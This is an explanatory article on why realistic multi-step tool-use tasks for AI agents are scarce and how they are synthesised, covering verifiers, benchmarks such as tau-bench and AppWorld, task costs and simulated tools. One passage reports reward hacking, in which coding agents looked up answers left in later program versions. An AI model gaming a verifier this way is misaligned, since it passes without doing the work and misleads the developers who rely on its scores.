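# The shortage of realistic tool-use tasks for AI agents, and the automated synthesis of harder ones

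## What a tool-use task is made of

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. The tools are software functions, such as searching a shop's catalogue, cancelling a flight or blocking a bank card. A task is a job that comes with a way to check whether the agent did it. Developers test agents on tasks and increasingly train them on tasks too. Realistic tasks that take many steps are scarce, so researchers now use language models and ordinary programs to write them. Tasks written this way are called synthetic tasks.

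### Buying a red mug

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple build imitation apps for training agents. In a small example from their paper, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, the task is to "buy a red mug" in a shopping app. The app has functions for searching products, reading reviews and creating orders, and a database of products, users, addresses, payment methods and past orders. The functions are the agent's tools, and together with the data they make up the environment. The purchase is simulated, so creating an order adds a row to a table.

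The agent has never seen the app, so an attempt might begin with it listing the available tools and reading their documentation. It then searches for "red mug" and gets back several products with their identification numbers. It checks that one is in stock, looks up the customer's saved address and card, places the order, and finally calls a function to declare the job finished. One attempt from start to finish is called a rollout, and the record of every message, call and result in it is called a trajectory. Szot and colleagues allow 32 turns per attempt. An agent that buys the mug but never calls the final function fails.

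Four things had to exist before the agent made its first call:

- **The instruction**, here "buy a red mug".
- **The starting database.** It must contain at least a red mug for sale and an account for the customer. Builders usually add distractor data on top, such as blue mugs, red plates and old orders, so that the agent has something to ignore.
- **The verifier**, a piece of code that inspects the database when the agent has finished and returns yes or no. For the mug it would look for a new order, on the right account, with a red mug in it.
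- **The reference solution**, a short program or list of calls known to complete the task.

Szot and colleagues write a task as T = (x, v, Db⁰, π\*), where x is the instruction, v the verifier, Db⁰ the starting database and π\* the reference solution. They keep a task only if the verifier returns no on the untouched database, v(Db⁰) = 0, and yes after the reference solution has run, v(Exec(π\*, Db⁰)) = 1.

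### When a part is missing or disagrees with the rest

Without an instruction, the agent has a shop to use but no goal. If the instruction asks for a red mug and the database has none, every attempt fails, and a developer reading the scores will probably blame the agent.

Without a verifier, somebody has to read and judge each trajectory. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts do this for 496 tasks, which took about 10.8 minutes per task. Szot and colleagues needed 1.8 million attempts just to evaluate their trained models on two sets of test tasks. Reading those attempts at the experts' pace would take about 324,000 hours.

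A task can run without a reference solution, so a missing one is easy to overlook. If an agent then fails every time, the scores don't show whether the agent is weak or the task is impossible. Even a working solution doesn't guarantee that the agent can complete the task. The language model that writes the solution for Szot and colleagues sees the whole database, so it can order product number 417 directly, while the agent has to find that product through the search function. The task would pass both checks even if the search function never returned the product.

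A mismatch between the parts is harder to spot than a missing part. Suppose the shop sells three red mugs but the verifier accepts only one of them. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *WebShop*, a simulated shopping site built from real Amazon products, for which crowd workers wrote shopping instructions. Many items satisfy "I want a red shirt", even though the worker was looking at one specific shirt. So the scoring compares the purchase with the attributes, options and price in the instruction, and a different shirt can earn full marks.

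In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of 89 command-line jobs. They found defects in 28 of the jobs, and in 57% of those 28 the instruction and the tests did not match. In one case, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instruction did not mention this requirement.

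The expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues covered four benchmarks for tool-calling agents, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of the 496 cases. Two of them, both from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, show the error running in opposite directions:

- A customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent answers $708, which is right. The verifier searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights, and fails the agent.
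- A customer wants to return two orders. The agent passes the customer to a human colleague and returns nothing. The database has not changed, the verifier expects an unchanged database, and the agent passes.

The first of Szot and colleagues' two checks would have caught the second case, because a verifier that accepts the starting database also accepts an agent that does nothing. Neither check would have caught the first case if the reference solution had contained the same wrong sum.

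### Steps, stored data, rules and users

The mug task takes a handful of calls. Tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates nine everyday apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, are longer. *ProST* (2025) reports an average of 9.8 calls per task. Later calls depend on what earlier ones returned, so mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time, and cannot repair an error, would finish a ten-call task about 60% of the time and a thirty-call task about 21% of the time. A failed call usually returns an error message, so real agents can often correct the mistake and try again. Long tasks therefore test how well an agent recovers from errors as well as how accurate its calls are.

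Some calls only read the database, while others write to it. A wrong write stays there, so a second mug may now be on order or an old order may be gone. A verifier that checks the final database can accept any route the agent took, but it must also detect changes that nobody asked for. *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent in charge of customer service for a shop or an airline, and the agent passes only if the final database is identical to the single expected one. Because writes persist, each attempt needs a fresh copy of the starting database, or the second agent will find the first one's mug already on order.

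τ-bench also gives the agent a domain policy, the written rules of the business. (Papers on reinforcement learning call the model itself "the policy", which is a different thing.) The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error. Other rules exist only in the document, such as how many free bags a given class of passenger may check, and the agent has to apply them itself. In one airline task the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid, and the agent should refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking.

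Rules make verification harder in two ways. First, an agent can break a rule and still reach the right database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues point out that an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's confirmation and still pass. Second, when the right response is only to refuse a request, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. A check that removes tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing would also remove these valid tasks.

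*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent search for the rules. The rules and product details of its simulated bank are spread across 698 documents, and 51 of the bank's tools appear only in those documents, so the agent can't use one of these tools without finding the document that describes it.

A tool-use task can also include a simulated user. In the "buy a red mug" task, the agent gets the whole request in the instruction. In τ-bench, the agent never sees the instruction, which goes to a second language model that plays the customer and reveals its wishes in conversation. The task writer therefore has to anticipate what the agent might ask the customer. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated user may pick a card in one attempt and a gift card in the next. The two attempts then leave the database in different states, and the verifier accepts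 only one of them. To prevent this, Yao, Shinn and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they were certain that only one outcome was possible.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. The agent can switch on roaming from its side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through it.

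A user who cannot answer causes a different problem. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as a test of function calling in real-world settings. In the benchmark's multi-turn part, the user reads lines from a fixed script. Two of that part's four categories leave out something the agent needs, either a tool or a detail such as which stock to buy, and the agent is supposed to ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scorer skips the turn in which the agent should ask, so an agent gets no credit for asking and loses nothing on that turn if it guesses and places an order.

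### Testing and training

These six benchmarks recur throughout the research on synthetic tasks.

| Benchmark | Setting | Tasks | User | What decides success | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Shopping site, 1.18 million products | 12,087 instructions | None | Match of attributes, options and price | Yao, Chen and colleagues |
| AppWorld | Nine everyday apps, 457 functions | 750 | None | Goal reached without unintended changes | Szot and colleagues |
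| BFCL multi-turn | Eight domains, 129 functions | 800 | Fixed script | Database state and returned values, turn by turn | Liu and Han |
| τ-bench | Shop and airline | 165 | Language model | Final database, plus required facts in the replies | Yao, Shinn and colleagues |
| τ²-Bench (telecom) | Telephone support | 114 | Language model with its own tools | Conditions on the final state | Barres and colleagues |
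| τ-Knowledge | Bank with 698 documents | 97 | Language model | Final database | Shi and colleagues |

Testing is the simpler use of a task. The tester runs the agent, usually several times per task, and reports the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. In customer service, an average can overstate how reliable the agent is, since a shop wants every return handled properly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass rate of 75% and an estimated pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. In their 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts.

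Training uses more tasks (Szot and colleagues generated 458,752) and uses them in two main ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories. Yao, Chen and colleagues collected more than 1,600 demonstrations from people shopping on WebShop. Szot and colleagues used a stronger model, GLM-5.2, as the expert. They gave it up to four attempts at each task, kept the first that the verifier accepted, and discarded the task if all four failed. Smaller models then learned to predict the expert's reasoning and actions word by word, but not the tool results, which come from the environment. The verifier is meant to keep failures out of the training data, and the smaller models learn to copy any that it wrongly accepts. The reference solution would be a poor substitute for the expert's trajectory because it is written with the right product already known,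 so it doesn't show how to search for it.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The verifier supplies the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. It compares several attempts at the same task with one another. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the score

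Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Say the agent tries four times to buy the mug and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25, the successful attempt scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the training step pushes the model towards the first and away from the others. Every word the model wrote in an attempt gets the same score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a pointless search on the way to a successful purchase earns as much credit as the purchase. And if all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every score is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the task contributes no learning signal, which is why the difficulty of a training task matters so much.

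### Task scarcity

Both kinds of training require someone to supply the tasks. A company that wants an agent for its own booking system can usually make a copy of the system for the agent to practise on. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba on letting an agent explore such a copy and turning what it finds into tasks, defines the environment as a set of states, a set of actions and the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. The environment has no goal, and it lacks the reward that reinforcement learning normally takes as given. Of the four parts of the red-mug task, only the database is present. Mai and colleagues call this task scarcity, meaning that the agent can act in the environment but nobody has written down anything for it to do there.

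## Why few realistic multi-step tasks exist

Benchmarks for tool use are small. AppWorld has 750 tasks, with 168 in one test set, 417 in another, and 165 for training and development. BFCL's multi-turn part has 800 tasks, and ASTRA-Bench has 939 in its hardest setting. Together these come to about 2,500 tasks, and Szot and colleagues generated more than 180 times as many to train their models.

### Public text leaves out the steps

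Language models learn most of what they know from public text, and little of that text records how people use business software step by step. A shop's website explains how to return a kettle, and a forum may hold a complaint about a return that went wrong, but neither contains the calls the clerk's software made to find the order, check its date and send the refund. Those calls stay in the company's logs. A recording of the clerk's screen would help, but it would not show what happened in the database. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues write in *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project that builds practice applications for agents, that "only a running application shows what an action caused".

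The evidence for this gap is indirect and comes from the effort task writers put into finding out what people want done. *OPENFORGE RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents write training tasks for other agents. To find realistic ideas for office and desktop tasks, the writing agents could search posts on X (formerly Twitter) for examples of people using such agents. For everyday tool use, the pipeline used ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. A post on X can suggest a task but doesn't include a database or a verifier, so the pipeline had to build those.

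Companies that already have users can build realistic tasks more easily. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and from start-ups that build training tasks. They give the example of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that can draw on its users' data to build tasks. University groups and companies that have yet to launch their agents have no such data.

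### Live services are poor places to practise

Letting the agent practise on real services removes the need for records but creates other problems. Most of these services offer an API, an interface through which other programs can call them. According to *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), many APIs require an access key, limit how many requests a user may send, or charge for use. They also change or shut down, so a test that works now may fail a few months later.

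Training makes all of this worse because it needs many attempts. Yu and colleagues ran eight attempts at each task in a training step. One pass through their 343 everyday tool-use tasks would take 2,744 attempts, and if each attempt needed ten calls, a live service would receive about 27,000 requests. They avoided this problem by running their tasks on copies instead of live services. They also tested on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that connects agents to real services. Excluding the optional services that require outside accounts or special data left them with 89 tasks.

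Websites are also hard to build tasks on. They slow down or block automated visitors, their prices and listings change from day to day, and task builders cannot reset them between attempts. Some owners object to agents altogether. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

The shortage is worst for the applications people most want help with, such as email, banking, health records and a company's internal systems. These require logins, and every attempt changes a real account. If an agent practised buying a mug from a real shop, eight successful attempts would place eight orders and charge the card each time. The developer also couldn't inspect the shop's database, and would have to judge success from what appeared on the screen. Pandya and colleagues point out that test makers can't hand out real people's passwords,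 so benchmarks on the live web consist almost entirely of tasks that don't require a login. Most of those tasks involve finding a page and reading information from it.

Copying the application avoids the login, but the copy starts with no data. A bank can hardly give its customers' records to a laboratory, so somebody has to invent customers with plausible accounts and histories. Researchers disagree about how practical this is. Yu and colleagues considered it impractical to create realistic websites along with their databases, so their 900 browser tasks for reinforcement learning run on real sites, and a language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether each attempt succeeded. Pandya and colleagues built copies with databases and trained an agent on twelve of them. The disagreement may be partly about standards, because a copy can look convincing without working properly. One laboratory researcher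 told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to throw together buggy websites that are useless for training.

### Getting the parts to agree

Even if the copy is good, somebody has to write the tasks, and a customer service task has more parts than "buy a red mug". The blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a shopper who wants to return an item. The agent has to follow a written return policy, look up the order, issue the refund and leave the database in the right state, all while talking to a simulated customer.

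A task's policy, order data, simulated customer and verifier depend closely on each other. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days and the writer wants the return to be approved. The order must be dated less than 30 days before the simulated shop's current date. The simulated customer needs enough information to identify the order when asked. The verifier must check that the right amount, after any discount, is refunded to the right card. If the writer later shortens the return period to 14 days, a 20-day-old order no longer qualifies. The agent should then refuse the return, the verifier must check that the order is unchanged, and the customer needs instructions for arguing instead of thanking the agent. A second request in the same conversation, such as exchanging another item and paying with the refund from the first, would add more dependencies.

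The writer also has to anticipate agents that cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to satisfy the verifier without doing the job still earns the reward, so training makes it do so more often. This is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training task. One described coding agents that looked up the answer in later versions of the program, which someone had left in the files. A start-up founder said that checking a task for such openings takes "many many iterations".

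Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed that even careful builders miss problems. A task that no agent solves may be impossible, so it needs a further check. Another founder wanted a second expert to solve any such task without having seen the answer, which means paying two experts for one task.

Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing large numbers of contractors and checking their work. One interviewee asked, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

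### What tasks cost

Several people told Barber and Denain that a task costs between $200 and $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a set the size of BFCL's multi-turn part would cost $160,000 to $1.6 million, and paying people to write Szot and colleagues' training set would cost $92 million to $917 million.

The application itself costs extra. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. At that price, two hundred copies would cost $4 million. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task.

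SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that had entered this market. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The amount it actually spent is not public. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks if none of it were spent on applications.

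These sums are still small compared with what laboratories spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues from such figures that cheap tasks waste more money than they save, and predicts that laboratories will soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task. Mechanize would profit if they did, but the arithmetic is still sound, because a $200 task with a broken verifier wastes $2,400 of computing and may teach the model something wrong.

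For the largest laboratories, then, price is probably not what limits the supply. The interviewees who build tasks for them complain far more about keeping up quality as they produce more. Price matters a great deal for everyone else, and the laboratories' purchases do little to help them. An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other customers, and some laboratories build their tasks in-house partly to keep their training priorities secret. A few companies may well have large numbers of realistic office tasks that researchers elsewhere can't train on or check for quality.

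### Tasks stop being useful

A task is also useful in training for only a limited time, and better training shortens that time. The agent learns nothing more from a task once it succeeds on every attempt, and builders often drop the task before then. One person told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might discard a task when the agent passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones.

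Test tasks are also less reliable if they appear on the web with their answers, because the next model may be trained on them and a high score may then reflect memory. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs them only through services that agree not to store any of the data. To avoid the same problem, Yu and colleagues removed from their training set the browser tasks that also appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use.

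Agents also get too good for a test. METR's experience in 2026 is the best-documented case. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This requires some tasks that are too hard for the model, because otherwise METR can't tell where the model's ability ends.

In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks. The number that would take a person eight hours or longer more than doubled, but only to 31. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the others. By the end of February the new set was already "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

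METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed much of the noise to the small number of very long tasks and the guesswork in their human completion times in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to about eight or 20 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

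Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. METR averages over several people where it can, which multiplies the cost. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs for such a task.

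METR extended its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

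That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have models write tests. But designing an AI evaluation from scratch is much more open-ended than writing a shopping task for an existing app, so the result doesn't settle whether models can do the easier job. Builders can also make existing tasks harder, as the TASTE project did with τ²-Bench.

### 365,000 tasks, mostly for programmers

Some kinds of tasks for agents are plentiful. In July 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and software for training models, announced a collection of about 365,000 tasks in software engineering, command-line work, and search. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how the company combined 23 existing sets so that one program can run them all. The sets that Yu and colleagues assembled for other kinds of work are far smaller, as are two sets of office tasks that Prime Intellect's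 *Own Your Intelligence* mentions.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Main origin | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | about 198,000 | Public code, real and inserted bugs | Prime Intellect |
| Search | about 137,600 | Research questions with known answers | Prime Intellect |
| Command line | about 28,600 | Includes questions from StackOverflow | Prime Intellect |
| Office workflows | 2,500 | Built by Prime Intellect and NVIDIA | Prime Intellect |
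| Web browsing | 900 | Existing tasks on real websites | Yu and colleagues |
| Automation across business apps | 600 | Built by Zapier | Prime Intellect |
| Everyday tools, such as email | 343 | Written by AI agents | Yu and colleagues |
| Desktop computer use | 252 | Written by AI agents | Yu and colleagues |

The comparison is rough because the top three rows add up many projects, while each of the others comes from one. The figures from Yu and colleagues also include only the tasks they used for reinforcement learning, and larger sets exist. Yu and colleagues mention MolmoWeb, a web-browsing agent trained on more than 200,000 tasks.

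The 365,000 also includes tasks that don't work. Prime Intellect checked several of the software sets much as Szot and colleagues checked theirs, by testing whether each task's tests fail when nothing has changed and pass once the known fix is in place. One set, SWE-rebench V2, shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 after these checks and some further filtering, yet all 32,079 count towards the total. Another set lost more than half its tasks, while a third set lost only 56 of 4,578. Without the tasks discarded from SWE-rebench V2, the total is about 339,000, and Prime Intellect had not yet checked every set. Even a much larger cut would leave far more tasks for coding agents than anyone has published for office work.

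Programmers publish their work in a form that is almost a task already. When somebody fixes a bug in open-source software, the bug report can serve as the instruction and the code before the fix as the starting state. The project's tests become the verifier, and the fix is the reference solution. All four parts are free to download from GitHub, where programmers share code. A developer can run the code on any computer without a login, let an agent break it, and start again from a clean copy. SWE-rebench V2 keeps collecting new fixes, which helps avoid leaks because a model can't have seen a fix newer than its training data.

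Builders can even make software tasks without waiting for a bug. SWE-smith takes a working program, inserts a bug and keeps the tests that now fail. The original program is the solution. This method supplied 83,519 tasks, about two-fifths of the software total. Terminal-Lego used language models to turn real problems from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into about 13,800 command-line tasks, and kept only those that worked when it ran them.

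Search tasks are plentiful for a different reason. A search agent only reads data, so there is no database to restore. Most of the search sets in the collection consist only of questions and a way to score the answers, and the agent uses its own search tool. A question may take many steps to answer, but the person writing it doesn't have to build a simulated environment, such as a shop.

Work such as issuing refunds and changing calendars has no public archive comparable to GitHub. A travel agent who rebooks a family after a cancelled flight doesn't publish the booking database from that morning, and nobody writes automatic tests for the result. Yu and colleagues say that fields such as browser and computer use have far fewer training tasks than coding, and fewer environments ready for reinforcement learning. They also report a shortage of harnesses, the software that gives a model tools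 and manages what it remembers. Builders in these fields often have to make an environment before they can write the first task. In coding, new environments are easy enough to set up that many have just one task each.

Coding agents have enough tasks overall, but few very long ones. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR had only 31 that would take a person a working day or more. Hundreds of thousands of bug fixes add few long tasks if most of the fixes are small.

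An agent for everyday work may need fewer tasks than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues first trained a model on 892 successful trajectories and then used reinforcement learning on their 343 everyday tasks. On ClawEval, a test of such work, the share of tasks it solved three times out of three rose from 14.3% to 31.7%. Their browser agent learned from a few thousand tasks and scored 63.0% on the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, while MolmoWeb learned from 200,000 and scored 35.3%. Although MolmoWeb did better on another benchmark, WebVoyager, by 78.2% to 72.3%, the Online-Mind2Web result shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a higher score. The two agents started from different models and had different training, so these scores can't show how much the choice of tasks contributed.

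Pandya and colleagues go further and argue that the main shortage is now in what each environment contains, because automatic methods already produce hundreds of environments and thousands of checkable tasks. They compared training on shallow and deep copies of the same kinds of application. In a deep copy, an agent can carry out every job its tasks call for from start to finish, and each finished job changes the stored data precisely enough for a verifier to check it. A booking site where the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. On one set of live websites, training on shallow copies lowered the agent's accuracy from 80% to 75%, and training on deep copies instead raised it from 80% to 85%.

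## Choosing the tools the tasks run on

Before writing any tasks, a builder has to decide what will respond to the agent's tool calls. It can be a real service, a language model that makes up plausible replies, or a purpose-built program backed by a database. This choice affects whether a task can change anything, whether a verifier has a final state to inspect, and whether the agent can practise on the tools or only imitate recordings.

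### Real services

Many services now publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing a service's functions and their inputs to an agent. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) found about 2,800 such services. They dropped those they couldn't reach over the web and those that required an outside account or access key, which left 871. They then tested the tools and dropped services that returned errors, which left 495.

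Five language models wrote tasks for these tools, three models attempted the tasks, and the real services responded to their tool calls. This produced 1.5 million trajectories that include the quirks of working services without anyone having to invent them. Training on this data raised the BFCL multi-turn score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 26.4% to 46.5%.

Excluding services that need an account also excludes any that hold a customer's orders or emails. Benchmarks on the live web have the same limit. Even in a wider search, most services had only lookup tools. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 804 MCP services, and only 181 had a tool that could change stored data. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see inside the services' databases, so they had a language model judge from the trajectory whether the agent had completed the task.

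### Replies made up by a language model

If a language model simulates the tool, the builder only has to describe what the tool does. ToolACE, an early dataset of this type, has 11,300 trajectories with invented tools and replies. Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) point out in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* that nobody can call ToolACE's tools. A model wrote the replies while the dataset was being made, and only those recorded replies remain. They are good enough for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning requires tools that can respond to new calls.

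SynthTools, by Castellani and colleagues, keeps the simulator, so an agent can continue to call the tools. It starts with 100 fields, such as finance or healthcare. A language model divides each field into subdomains, lists tasks that people do in each subdomain, and invents tools for each task. For example, the field of financial trading includes the subdomain of options strategies, where one task is calculating the volatility implied by an option's price, and one tool for that task is a "Black Scholes Calculator". Each tool has a description, parameters, the errors it can return and an output format. The tools for one task, usually 10 to 14, form an environment.

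When an agent calls a tool, the simulator works in two stages:

1. **Checking the call.** Ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types. A language model then checks what code can't easily check, such as whether the inputs contradict each other or the current state of the task. A bad call gets an error message.
2. **Writing the reply.** The model has a record of the current state, which Castellani and colleagues call metadata. If the call concerns something in the record, the model works out the answer from it, so a full flight returns "no seat available". Otherwise it invents plausible data in the right format.

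Castellani and colleagues used a program to check the simulator's replies to calls whose answer was already in the state record, and 98% of 498 replies were right. They read another 200 replies themselves, to malformed calls, calls that broke a tool's rules, and valid requests for new data, and 94% were right. They also had the simulator imitate 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs, and it matched the real tools on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches came from doing checks in a different order, such as checking the login before or after the parameters.

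The 85,447 tools were too many for people to check by hand, so a second language model judged their replies. It was right 97% of the time on the 698 replies and test cases with known answers. It then reviewed eight to ten test calls per tool, and a tool was kept if it made at most one mistake. This left 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments.

These accuracy figures are for single replies, and a simulator's errors accumulate over a task. If nothing caught them, an eight-call task would run without a fault about 78% of the time at 97% accuracy, and 61% of the time at 94%. SynthTools can have the judge check replies during a task and request new ones, which should help, but the audit doesn't measure whether whole tasks stay consistent.

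Castellani and colleagues made 79,925 tasks by building each one from smaller ones. A model proposes a sensible sequence of tools within one environment, then writes a small task and its correct call for each tool in turn. An agent attempts each small task, and if its call is correct, the simulator updates the state and moves on. Finally, a model merges the steps into one instruction.

One task is a return of two items with defective screens. The agent must check that the customer is eligible, email her, restock the items, issue the refund and record it in the accounts, using eight tools. The instruction is unusually helpful, giving the price of each item, the tax rate, the accounting code and even the final refund of $649.48. A real customer would only say that the screens were broken.

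Castellani and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on trajectories from these tasks, and all three improved on all four tests. The scores of the largest, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 58.3% to 65.1% on ACEBench, from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, from 69.0% to 70.1% on the "non-live" part of BFCL, and from 43.2% to 53.8% on the "live" part.

Xu and colleagues present API-Bank and the live part of BFCL as evidence that the skills carry over to real interfaces. API-Bank runs working versions of 73 common APIs. The live part of BFCL is a weaker test than its name suggests. They label its scores "AST", which means a program compares the model's call with the expected one without sending the model's call to any service. The models clearly got better at writing correct calls to unfamiliar interfaces, but the live scores don't measure how well they handle what a real service sends back.

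### The order that comes back

The typical failure of a simulated tool takes several steps to appear. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 1042 and then list the active orders. In step 3 the agent cancels the order, and the simulated tool confirms the cancellation. The agent spends the next five steps updating an address and tracking two parcels. In step 9 it requests the active orders, and the model simulating the tool writes a plausible list that still includes order 1042.

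The agent might reasonably respond to this false reply by cancelling the order again or telling the customer that it is still coming. A model trained on a trajectory with the second cancellation learns to repeat cancellations that have already worked. In reinforcement learning, an agent could fail the task because of the tool's error.

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator, SimSAT, to avoid this problem. For every call, the model simulating the tool receives the task, the earlier calls to the same app, and its own replies to them. Because it has the task, nobody has to fill a database first. If the task is to remove everything over $20 from a shopping cart, the model can generate a cart with steak and salmon above that price. Code checks the format of each reply, a language model checks the reply against the history, and the simulator has to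 correct any reply that fails.

Even so, cancelled orders sometimes reappear in later replies. Lee and colleagues had a stronger model review 26,716 replies from successful trajectories, and 96.0% were valid. But most of those replies didn't depend on anything the agent had changed. Among 469 that did, like the order list in step 9, only 88.7% were right, even after all the checks.

Lee and colleagues made a second dataset with a simulator that was given no history, and trained the same models on both. The models trained with history did better in all 28 comparisons. On AppWorld's normal test set, Qwen3.5-9B solved 25.2% of tasks before training, 58.7% after training without history and 74.5% after training with it. Training it on ToolACE instead lowered its score to 18.6%. About two-thirds of Qwen3.5-9B's improvement on this test came without history, so a model can learn a lot from imitating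 trajectories even when the simulator keeps no record of earlier steps.

Storing replies and repeating them doesn't solve the problem. RandomWorld, the system that Sullivan and colleagues built, does this so that the same call always gets the same answer. That works for a film's release date, but a list of active orders should change after a cancellation, and a reply stored beforehand would still include the cancelled order.

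In a database, order 1042 is a row in a table. The cancel function changes that row's status, and the list function returns only rows whose status is active. The cancelled order can't reappear in a later step because both functions use the same row. The list function can still have a bug, but it will fail the same way every time, so a test can find it. The verifier can also check the database's final state, and the builder can restore the starting state by copying a file.

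### What generated software costs

The shopping app with the red mug has a database like this. A language model can write such apps cheaply, and two projects from early 2026 did so on a large scale.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a model go through existing collections of tasks and work out what kind of system each task would need. The model then planned the system's data, rules and tools, and wrote them as a Python program. To test each program, one model made 100 calls to its tools while another read the code and checked each result. The researchers kept programs that behaved correctly at least 85% of the time.

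In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from the names of 100 popular websites and had a model expand them into 1,000 scenarios. For each scenario, the model wrote ten tasks, then a database that could support them, then sample data, and finally the tools. Whenever code failed to run, the model got the error message and tried again.

| | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|
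| Environments | 191 | 1,000 |
| Tasks | about 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Tools per environment | 18.6 | 35.1 |
| Lines of code per environment | 662 | 1,985 |
| Cost per environment | about $1.02, plus $0.06 per task | about $0.57 |
| Environments with bugs | 83–88% | 74–83% |
| Tasks blocked by bugs | 47–57% | 12–14% |

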